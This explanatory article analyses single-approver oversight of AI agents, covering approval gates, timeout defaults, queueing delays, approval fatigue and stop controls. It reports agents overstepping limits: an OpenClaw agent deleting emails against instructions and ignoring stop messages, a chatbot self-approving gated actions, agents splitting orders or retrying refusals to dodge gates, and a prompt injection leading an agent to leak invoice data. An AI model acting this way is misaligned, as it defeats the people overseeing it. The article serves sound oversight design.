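# Single-approver oversight of AI agents: how it fails and what can replace it

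## What a single-approver design is

Single-approver oversight is a way of supervising AI agents in which every action that needs human permission goes to the same person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with other software that can call and run external tools. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to use with it, such as "pay invoice", an amount and an account number. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. A person can step in after the model writes a call and before the software runs it.

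Suppose a company runs two kinds of agent. Its purchasing agents compare suppliers, place orders and pay invoices. Its software agents maintain the ordering system by editing code, running commands and changing the customer database. The agents do most of this work unsupervised, but the operations manager must approve payments above $5,000, changes to a supplier's bank details, deletions of data and changes to the live system. Each of these is an escalation, meaning a proposed action that the software pauses and sends to a person for a decision. The approval gate is the point in the software where the agent waits for that decision.

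Suppose a purchasing agent writes a call to pay $18,400 to a new bank account for an existing supplier. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, describes how a gate handles the call. The software saves a snapshot of the whole call, including its values, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. It then asks a manager for approval and suspends that task, though the agent can work on others. If the manager approves, the software reloads the snapshot and resumes from where it stopped, so it makes the same payment the manager saw. If the manager refuses, the software tells the agent why.

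The manager may also not answer at all. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists timeout as an outcome alongside approval and rejection, and lets each organisation choose whether a timeout ends the action or holds it. This setting, the timeout default, can be to deny the action, keep waiting or, more dangerously, allow it. A programmer can set the default to allow by accident. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* contains sample code for an expense approval that waits up to seven days. The first version processes the expense without checking that an approval came back, and a later version adds the check and stops with an error if none did. If an expired wait returns nothing, as the later version assumes, the first version would pay an expense that nobody had approved.

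### One person, one yes

In a single-approver design, all escalations go to one person, and only that person's approval is needed for an action to go ahead. Nobody else can answer a request. The same person covers every agent and every kind of action, so the $18,400 payment and a software agent's request to delete old customer records land in the same queue.

A design with a deputy approver is not a single-approver design, even if the deputy is rarely consulted. Another Cloudflare sample, for example, sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24, so a company that does this has a second approver. The definition also covers only escalation to a human, which is narrower than some technical uses of the word. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the higher authority that receives the decision can also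 be a more-authorised agent or an external workflow.

A single-approver design is most easily confused with a user approving their own agent's actions. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and clicks "allow" before the agent runs each command, approval also comes from one person. But the programmer set the task and is present while the agent works. The operations manager receives requests from agents that other people started, and isn't present while those agents work.

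With a shared inbox, one approval is still enough, but any member of a group can give it, so one person's holiday doesn't stop the work. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* lets a company set an approval stage to work this way ("First to respond") or to require approval from the whole group ("Everyone must approve").

Monitoring does not require permission before the agent acts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action from review after it. In practice, the difference shows when the person does nothing. For example, a monitored agent can still make a payment, whereas an approval gate stops the payment unless the person approves it. If the gate allows the payment by default after a timeout, it is effectively monitoring with a delay.

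Naming an accountable person is also different from routing requests to them. A company can hold its operations manager accountable for everything the agents do without sending that manager any approval requests. Or it can have a junior employee approve requests while a director is accountable.

### How current products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for approval while the agent is running. Most ask about one command or call at a time. The triggers vary. Some products ask before nearly every action. Others confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely, and ask only before it reaches outside. Still others decide when to ask by looking for dangerous patterns or following rules the user wrote.

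Designs also differ in the answers a person can give. The minimum is allow or deny. The most common form adds an "always allow" option, and each use of it permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. The programming framework LangChain also lets the person edit the action before approving it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, see a common pattern in designs from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain: the agent pauses before a consequential action, a person gets structured information, and work resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

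OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents, now differ in who reviews their actions by default. Codex can edit files and run commands inside its working folder, but asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these requests go to the user by default, though the user can send eligible ones to an automated reviewer. If that reviewer times out, the action does not run. Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on most of its subscription plans would start with an automated reviewer instead, and later versions extended this to every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, in unattended runs where nobody has set a permission mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless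 the developer has set up a rule or program to grant it.

An agent's behavior can differ from what its interface shows the user. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, without telling the user, when a permission was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser.

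Business workflow products come closest to the operations manager's position. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the process stops until the person named in an "Assigned to" field responds. In the worked example, an AI stage screens expense claims. Claims of up to $5,000 that pass are approved with no further review, while larger ones go to a manager, then to a second AI check and a finance review. The company handles its purchasing in roughly the same way, but without the last two stages. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes a related feature that emails questions to designated reviewers and feeds their answers back into the process.

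### What the measurements cover

Most of the measurements come from people approving their own agents' actions. For instance, the 1,053 paid testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were answering prompts in their own test sessions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the mechanisms agents use in practice all route decisions through the user. Copilot Studio is an exception, but the claim is true of the coding agents that researchers have mostly studied.

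Some of this should carry over to a designated approver. Repetition dulls an approver's attention whether or not they started the agent, and a one-line prompt gives a manager no more information than it gives a programmer.

User-study findings that depend on the approver's knowledge of the task transfer poorly to a designated approver. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% said they looked harder at requests they hadn't expected. Both judgments require knowing what the agent is supposed to be doing. The operations manager didn't set the task and has to infer it from the request. But the manager isn't waiting for the agent to finish, so may feel less pressure to approve without checking, and may know the suppliers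 far better than the paid testers knew the study's code. It's hard to say whether these differences make the manager a better or worse approver overall, so the user studies are good evidence of how approval goes wrong but much weaker evidence of how often a designated approver will miss something.

### What the approver must be

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. The approval step works only if the approver is reachable, attentive, correctly informed, able to judge and free to refuse.

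An approver is reachable if they see the request and answer before the time limit, and attentive if they consider whether to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of agents must supervise them while pursuing their own goals. The operations manager has a similar problem, because they have other work besides approving requests.

Whether an approver is correctly informed depends partly on screen design. Wang and colleagues found that the default prompts in Manus and in ChatGPT's Actions feature ask for permission with almost no context, while Claude Code shows the raw command, which helps only people who can read commands. The source of the information also matters. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, and one interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something unexpected.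 A manager who sees "routine update of supplier record" knows less than one who sees the old and new account numbers side by side. Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, including all its arguments.

I expect one approver for a whole company to struggle most with judging the requests. The operations manager can spot an odd steel price but may not know what a database command will delete. Mitchell and colleagues write that an approver has to assess each decision point as a task expert, and few people are experts in both purchasing and databases.

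An approver's freedom to refuse depends on their position in the company. If a refusal halts the production line and brings an angry call from the factory, while a bad approval may never be discovered, the manager has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the request itself. A refusal also has to be effective. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach, because otherwise an agent can respond to a refusal by trying a slightly different route to the same end.

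### The chance that a harmful action runs

Four quantities determine how much protection the gate gives.

- e is the share of harmful actions that the system escalates.
- a is the chance that the approver answers in time.
- d is the timeout default: 1 if the system allows the action when no answer comes, 0 if it denies it. A request that keeps waiting counts as 0 for as long as it waits.
- m is the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the approver answers with a yes. The remainder, 1 − m, is the catch rate.

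The probability that a harmful action runs is then

(1 − e) + e[(1 − a)d + a·m]

The first term covers actions that never reach the gate. The brackets contain the escalations that time out and run anyway, followed by those the approver lets through.

With illustrative values of e = 0.9, a = 0.95 and m = 0.5, the rules fail to flag 100 of every 1,000 harmful actions, and those run. The other 900 go to the operations manager, who answers 855 in time and approves half of those, or about 428. If unanswered requests are denied by default, about 528 harmful actions run in total, so the probability that a harmful action runs is about 0.53. If they are allowed by default, the 45 unanswered actions also run, which raises the probability to about 0.57.

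At these values the miss rate matters most. Halving it to 0.25 lowers the deny figure from 0.53 to 0.31, while halving the share of harmful actions that escape escalation lowers it only to 0.50. Even a perfect approver would leave the figure at 0.10, because that share of harmful actions never reaches the approver. For example, if an agent splits a $9,000 order into two $4,500 orders, each falls under the company's limit and neither goes to the manager.

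The formula treats the four quantities as separate, but in a real company they affect one another. The obvious way to raise e is to escalate every action, which reduces the first term to zero. But this also fills the manager's queue with harmless requests, and a longer queue can make the manager answer later and read more quickly. In the example, a rise in the miss rate from 0.50 to about 0.56 would cancel the whole gain. The formula also assumes that the agent proposes an action only once. If the agent can try again after a refusal, and the manager's second judgement is independent of the first and no better, a miss rate of 0.5 becomes a 75% chance that the manager approves one of two answered requests.

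Under a deny default, raising availability (a) from 0.95 to 1 makes the result slightly worse, 0.55 instead of 0.53, because the manager now approves half of the requests that would have expired. An approver who never answers stops every harmful escalation, along with every useful one. The formula counts only harmful actions that run, so the late orders and stalled repairs have to be measured separately.

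## Delay and absence: when one person cannot answer in time

A request can miss its deadline because the approver is still working through earlier requests, or because the approver is asleep, on a plane, on holiday, locked out of the account or no longer at the company. Quicker reviews and fewer requests help an overloaded approver, but absence needs a different remedy.

### How a queue builds up behind one approver

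Suppose the operations manager takes 3 minutes on average to review a request, and so can handle 20 an hour. If 10 arrive each hour, the manager is busy only half the time, but some requests still wait because they don't arrive evenly spaced. Sometimes none comes for 20 minutes and then four arrive together, and the manager can't use the earlier idle time to review them.

Queueing theory gives the average wait. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ the number the approver can handle per hour. The approver is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. A new request finds, on average, ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, counting the one under review. Each of those takes 1/μ hours, so the mean wait before the approver opens the new request is

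W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1/μ

When requests arrive at 10 an hour, a new request has one ahead of it on average and waits an average of 3 minutes. At 18 an hour, it has nine ahead and waits 27 minutes, and at 19 an hour, it has 19 ahead and waits 57 minutes. At 20 or more, the approver cannot keep up, and the wait grows for as long as requests arrive at that rate.

A second approver who shares the queue shortens the wait by much more than half:

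| Requests per hour | Mean wait, one approver | Answers later than 10 minutes, one approver | Mean wait, two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 min | 19% | 12 s |
| 18 | 27 min | 72% | 46 s |
| 19 | 57 min | 85% | 52 s |

When either of two approvers can approve a request alone, as in a shared inbox, it waits only if both are busy. At 18 requests an hour, that happens about 28% of the time. Requiring both to approve would not reduce waiting in this way.

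The column of late answers counts review time as well as waiting time, and it assumes that late requests stay in the queue. If the software removes them at the deadline, the approver spends less time on them and answers more of the others in time. The column still shows that a, the chance that the approver answers in time, depends on how many requests arrive. With a ten-minute limit and no removal, the same person has an a of 0.81 at 10 requests an hour and 0.28 at 18.

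These figures assume that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times vary widely around their average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, which multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The table uses c² = 1. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, c² would be 0 and one approver's waits would halve. If instead 95 requests in 100 took one minute and the other five took 41, the average would still be 3 minutes, but the mean wait at 10 requests an hour would rise from 3 minutes to about 14. An approver for a whole company should probably expect a similar mix, such as a run of routine invoices followed by a database change that they have to ask somebody about.

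Random arrival is the weaker assumption, because agents often start on the same schedule or react to the same event. Suppose ten purchasing agents check stock every hour and all send a request on the hour. The manager still gets 10 requests an hour and is busy half the time. But if each review takes exactly 3 minutes, the last request waits 27 minutes for its review to begin, and the average wait is 13.5 minutes. With a ten-minute limit, three of the ten requests get an answer and seven expire. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene.

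### When an escalation is too slow

How long an approval can safely take depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for turning the rules agents must follow into software checks, requires every escalation rule to state a reversibility window, the time within which somebody can still stop or undo the action with little effort or harm. If the expected wait exceeds that window, Besanson calls the escalation "structurally too slow". The approver can't fix this by working harder, because the delay comes from the number of requests and the number of people reviewing them.

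Besanson gives a purchasing example based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. When an agent proposes a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the software suspends the order and sends it to a group of procurement managers. They have 10 minutes to approve, refuse or change it, and a changed order goes through the checks again. If nobody answers in time, the software denies the order. The company chooses the threshold and the time limit, and Besanson did not derive either figure from data.

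The example assumes two managers who each take six minutes per review. In Besanson's simulation of a purchasing agent, this staffing left the managers busy about 42% of the time, which implies roughly 8.4 requests an hour and a mean wait of 77 seconds. If one manager is absent, the same load keeps the other busy 84% of the time, and the mean wait rises to just over 31 minutes, three times the window.

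For a single approver, Besanson's rule means that the expected wait stays inside the window only while the approver is busy less than r/(1 + r) of the time, where r is the window divided by the average review time. With a 600-second window and six-minute reviews, r is 1.67, so one manager can be busy at most 62.5% of the time, or 6.25 requests an hour. Besanson's sample configuration also contains a group with only one member, who reviews first-time suppliers. Those reviews take 30 minutes each, but the window is four hours, so r is 8 and that person can be busy up to 89% of the time. A single approver is therefore much better suited to decisions that can wait, even if each review takes longer.

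The rule is too lenient because it uses the average wait. At 6.25 requests an hour, a third of the orders wait more than ten minutes before the manager opens them, and more than half get their decision after the deadline. A company would do better to limit the share of late answers.

The reversibility window is also an awkward deadline for an action that the gate is still holding, because it measures how long somebody has to undo the action after it runs. The deadline for approval depends instead on how long the company can go without the action. A bank transfer may become irreversible seconds after it leaves, yet waiting a day for approval may do no harm, so the two time limits need to be set separately.

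If the wait is too long, Besanson suggests adding operators, escalating earlier, blocking that type of action outright, or denying it when no answer comes. Agents can also take the rules into account when planning, so that fewer of their actions need a decision. Besanson argues that halving requests this way helps a saturated queue more than adding operators does. But when a single approver receives 18 requests an hour, halving them cuts the mean wait to about two and a half minutes, while adding a second approver cuts it to 46 seconds. The claim is more plausible for a team of ten, where an eleventh member adds little capacity. Halving the requests also avoids paying another salary. In Besanson's simulation, the software escalated about 160 of every 1,000 orders, which would take 16 hours to review at six minutes each.

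### Why a long queue makes careful checking costlier

An overloaded approver can also reduce delays, without anyone's permission, by reading faster. If the operations manager cuts the average review from 3 minutes to 90 seconds, the mean wait at 18 requests an hour falls from 27 minutes to 74 seconds.

Bartolucci and Vivo show why this can be a rational choice, even for someone who isn't tired. Every minute spent on one request delays all the requests behind it, so a minute of the reviewer's time costs more when the queue is long. Call that cost θ. In their model, the reviewer glances at an AI's draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that probability is above

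π* = θ/(κK)

where K is the loss if an error gets through and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. The reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

The cost θ also depends on the reviewer's own choices, since longer reviews lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ that is consistent with the queue it produces. In one numerical example, they keep the arrival rate the same but make risky drafts more common, and the threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.33. The reviewer then passes drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of an error, because risky drafts take longer to check, which slows the queue and raises the cost of checking any draft.

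This is a model with assumed values, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test it on real reviewers. It also assumes that the reviewer weighs other people's waiting time against the loss from an error. A manager who could lose their job over a bad payment, but not over a late one, would check more than the model predicts. Still, the model gives a reason other than fatigue for reviewers to check less under a heavy load. If the approver has too few hours, telling them to be more careful lengthens the queue.

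Hasty approvals also create work later. A payment that the manager approves in a hurry on Monday may lead to two hours of phone calls to the bank on Thursday. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that take people an hour on average with AI-drafted versions that take 51 minutes, including later corrections. Despite the lower average, a few very long corrections make the AI queue slower than the manual one, unless there is enough work to keep the manual team busy more than about 76% of the time.

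### Code review as a bottleneck

The best 2026 field data on overloaded human review come from software teams. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues traditionally review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI.

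Pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month.

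According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about rarer harms, because reversal counts miss outages and undiscovered defects.

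That company could at least spread the load over more reviewers, which a single-approver design rules out. If the operations manager started with 6 requests an hour, the mean wait would be just over a minute. The same 3.1-fold growth would raise the load to 18.6 requests an hour and the mean wait to 40 minutes.

AI assistance does not clearly solve the problem of reviewer overload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The survey found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling the extra volume AI creates, and the interviews suggest that reviewers may adopt AI because they already have too much to review.

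Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long either. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that review works only while the number of items multiplied by the time each takes stays within the reviewers' capacity. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company has more control over its load than a patent office does, because it decides how many agents to run and can cap their requests.

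### When nobody is there

An approver who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, but agents can keep running during those hours. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional piece for Anthropic's automated reviewer, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If it had needed a manager's approval at 10:05 p.m., it could have sat idle all night.

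If the approver doesn't answer in time, the timeout default determines whether an escalated action runs. With no approver, a is 0. Under a deny default, a harmful action then runs with probability 1 − e, where e is the share of harmful actions that the system escalates. Under an allow default, the probability is 1, the same as if the company had no gate.

A deny default hurts whoever needed the action, such as a factory that doesn't get its steel. Besanson requires this default and calls it fail-safe, which is true only where doing nothing is safe. Suppose that at 2 a.m. an agent finds somebody using a stolen password to copy customer records, and asks to disable the account. If the request times out and the software denies it, the copying continues. For protective actions like this, the company needs either someone awake to approve them or a narrow permission granted in advance.

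If requests wait while the approver is away, the approver comes back to a backlog. Suppose the operations manager takes a 40-hour working week off while 10 requests arrive each hour. The manager returns to 400 requests. If the manager can handle 20 an hour and new ones keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog takes another 40 hours to clear. If 18 requests arrived each hour instead, clearing it would take nine working weeks. Old requests can also go stale. If the software saved the exact payment on Friday and the manager approves it on Tuesday, the software will make that payment even if a colleague has already settled the invoice by hand, unless it checks again first.

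Allowing requests by default when the approver doesn't answer in time keeps the work moving, but it shifts the risk to people who had no say, such as the customers whose records an agent deletes. Besanson objects that this default cancels the escalation rule just when the approver is overloaded. Anyone who can fill the queue with junk requests can also get a harmful one through unseen. The default is easiest to defend for cheap, reversible actions such as reordering printer paper, but reviewing those afterwards would serve the same purpose without the wait.

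Companies can combine defaults, holding some requests and denying others. In Besanson's configuration, the person who reviews new suppliers works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. Outside those hours, the software holds a request if the office will open within the request's four-hour window and denies it otherwise. On a weekday, it holds a request sent at 6 a.m. but denies one sent at 6 p.m.

### Deputies, lost credentials and succession

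A deputy usually covers for an absent approver. Besanson's procurement managers have someone on call for emergencies outside office hours, and a request is denied if that person is unavailable too. On-call schedules and groups in which any few members can approve spread the duty across more people.

A deputy helps only if the handover works without the absent approver. If the approver has to activate the deputy, an accident on the way to work leaves nobody in charge. The software can instead pass a request on after a set time, but the deputy then gets only what remains of the time limit. With a ten-minute limit and a handover after eight, the deputy has two minutes. The deputy also needs enough practice to judge the requests, which is hard to get from covering two weeks a year.

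Deputies should have their own accounts. If a manager going on holiday shares a password instead, the work continues, but the log records the deputy's decisions under the manager's name. The company can't tell later who approved what, and it can't withdraw the deputy's access without locking out the manager.

A manager who loses the phone they use to sign in may be unable to approve requests even when they are at their desk. The company therefore needs a recovery procedure, but whoever can reset the manager's login can also sign in as the manager and approve requests. Requiring two people for a reset and notifying others reduces that risk, though it makes recovery slower.

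Death and sudden departure are the extreme cases. Many people misunderstand the best-known example, the death of Gerald Cotten in India in December 2018. Cotten was chief executive of QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to CTV News, most people thought investors lost their money because only he had the passwords to the exchange's encrypted wallets.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX* (2020) instead attributes the collapse to fraud by Cotten, while noting that these are staff views that no tribunal or court has tested. Clients lost $169 million, about $115 million of it through Cotten's fraudulent trading (Ontario Securities Commission, *OSC publishes investigative report of QuadrigaCX*), and spare passwords would not have recovered that money.

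The case is still a warning about sole control. Cotten had been in sole control of the company since 2016, and the regulator, as quoted by Banking Dive, says he ran it with "no proper system of internal oversight". A succession plan that only handed over the keys would have come too late. Somebody else has to be able to inspect the records while the approver is still in the job. An AI approval gate therefore needs a second person who can read the log of requests and decisions, even if that person can't approve anything. The authority to approve should also be attached to a role, so that the company can appoint a successor without the previous holder's help.

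### The power to stop

Approval controls an action before it runs. Once an agent is doing damage, somebody needs a way to interrupt it, and the person who approves requests may not have one.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails and kept going when she messaged it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to the computer to end it.

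Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens an agent's earlier conversation when it gets too long for the model. If the shortened version leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. Her diagnosis would explain why the agent's success on the small inbox was a poor guide to its behavior on the larger one.

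Her instruction looked like an approval gate, but it was only text for the model to follow. Discussing the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily a boundary that the system enforces. A real gate would have held the deletion for her approval even if the model had forgotten her instruction.

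The agent's failure to stop was a separate fault. Yue first told it "do not do that". PC Gamer describes a reply to her saying that the single word "stop" would have made the agent abort, but that she would have needed to repeat it for each task in the queue. A stop control should work from a phone and act on the software that runs the agent, by ending the process or withdrawing the agent's access to the inbox, so that nobody has to guess the right word in an emergency. It should also cancel waiting tasks and any actions that the approver has allowed but the software has not yet run.

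An organization can give many more people the power to stop an agent than the power to approve its actions. A mistaken approval can lose $18,400, while a mistaken stop usually just causes a delay. Some tasks are unsafe to interrupt, such as a database change that leaves records inconsistent if it halts halfway, and developers need to build safe stopping points into them. But in most cases, a clerk who sees an agent emptying the customer database should be able to stop it without first finding the operations manager.

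## Approval fatigue in people who supervise AI agents

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe people who approve one agent prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Such approvers still answer on time, so the queue looks normal, but they miss a larger share of the requests they should reject.

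Tiredness is only one possible cause of approval fatigue, despite the name. One other is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they have seen many times, so an approver may hardly notice the hundredth identical approval box. Tiredness works through depletion: making decisions wears people out, and they take the easy option even on an unfamiliar request. An alert approver may also choose not to read requests, because nearly all of them are harmless and reading takes time. Or an approver may read every word and still be unable to tell that the action is harmful.

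These causes call for different remedies. Rest should help with depletion, but it won't teach an operations manager what a database command does. Varying a prompt's appearance may reduce habituation, but it gives no new reason to read to someone who has decided that reading isn't worthwhile. Inability to judge is as bad on the first request as on the hundredth, so it isn't really fatigue. The causes look the same in the approval log, which shows only that a harmful request was approved.

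### Habituation

Habituation is the best documented of these causes, mostly through research on computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people the same warnings repeatedly while measuring their brain activity with functional MRI (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in visual processing centers dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with later ones. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held attention substantially better. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements gave the same result.

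*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also examined whether people behave less safely, which a weaker brain response alone doesn't prove. The study followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and found that they heeded permission warnings substantially less over time. The decline was slower when the warnings varied in appearance. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) measured brain activity and eye movements over a five-day workweek and found that a night's sleep only partly restores attention. An approver who sees the same box every day may therefore start Tuesday less attentive than they started Monday.

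### The dispute over decision fatigue

The evidence for depletion is much weaker. The idea comes from research on "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, one of two groups does a task that needs self-control, and then both groups do another. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recount that their analysis of published studies had found a medium-sized ego-depletion effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team then corrected for bias in small studies and got an effect close to zero. Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 people and couldn't reproduce the effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary on that project, objected that the project's tiring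 task was too weak. In the original task, people formed a habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to break it under more complicated rules. The replication used the complicated rules from the start, so people had no habit to break.

A larger attempt, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), used two procedures. Researchers at 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under the effect the researchers had expected. When they put back the participants they had excluded, they found a significant but tiny effect of 0.08. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this test doesn't settle the question either. Even if they are right, an effect this hard to find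 in thousands of people is a poor explanation for approvers who miss most of what they should catch.

Laboratory tasks last minutes, so field data on whole working days are more relevant to an approver. In the best-known field study, judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) write in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that critics have mostly argued that the parole study overestimated the effect. The team set out to run a stricter test.

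Andersson and colleagues obtained records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift took calls from the same pool of patients as nurses who had just started. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had handled about four. Before seeing the data, the researchers predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their usual ratings and rate more callers as urgent, to be safe. They also compared calls before and after breaks. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it did.

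Other health studies have found evidence of decision fatigue. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies and found clear evidence in 45% of the quantitative tests, though researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently. A positive result can also be misleading if something other than fatigue explains the pattern. In the Swedish records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the difference is more likely to arise because different people call at night, when local clinics are closed, than because nurses are fatigued.

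Having too much to do at once may matter more than having already made many decisions. Handel, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that the same emergency physicians admitted 28% more patients of the same kind under the heaviest cognitive load than under the lightest. *'Decision fatigue' in hospitalists*, an article in the trade magazine *Today's Hospitalist*, describes a study of two hospitals in which high patient numbers were a bigger factor than days worked.

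Approving an agent's prompts is far more monotonous than the Swedish nurses' work, so the Swedish result doesn't show that approvers' judgment holds up. The nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, each about a different person's problem, and judged 16% to be highly urgent. A programmer can answer 21 prompts in a few minutes and find all of them harmless. The nurses' consistency is good evidence that a day of varied, demanding decisions need not impair a person's judgment, but they had little chance to become habituated.

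### Choosing not to read

Suppose the operations manager's time costs $1 a minute and a proper check of a payment request takes 3 minutes. A bad payment loses $18,400, and a proper check always catches it. If one request in 1,000 is bad, each check saves $18.40 on average and costs $3, so the manager should check them all. If one in 10,000 is bad, a check saves only $1.84 on average. Checking breaks even when about one request in 6,100 is bad.

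Economists call this rational inattention. In Andersson and colleagues' version, a person weighs the benefit of more information against the mental effort of getting it. When getting information takes more effort, the person gathers less and relies more on what they already believed. An approver who has seen a thousand harmless requests already believes that the next one is harmless. The approver can also weigh effort and benefit differently from the company, because the approver spends the three minutes while somebody else may bear the loss.

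Many users of coding agents turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the users had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Habituation alone wouldn't lead anyone to open the settings, so at least some of these users have decided that the prompts aren't worth their time.

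### Being unable to judge

Sometimes the request doesn't include the information an approver needs. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving it authorizes whatever code is in that file. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompts gave users too little information about what the command would do to their files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the missing information matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so someone who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

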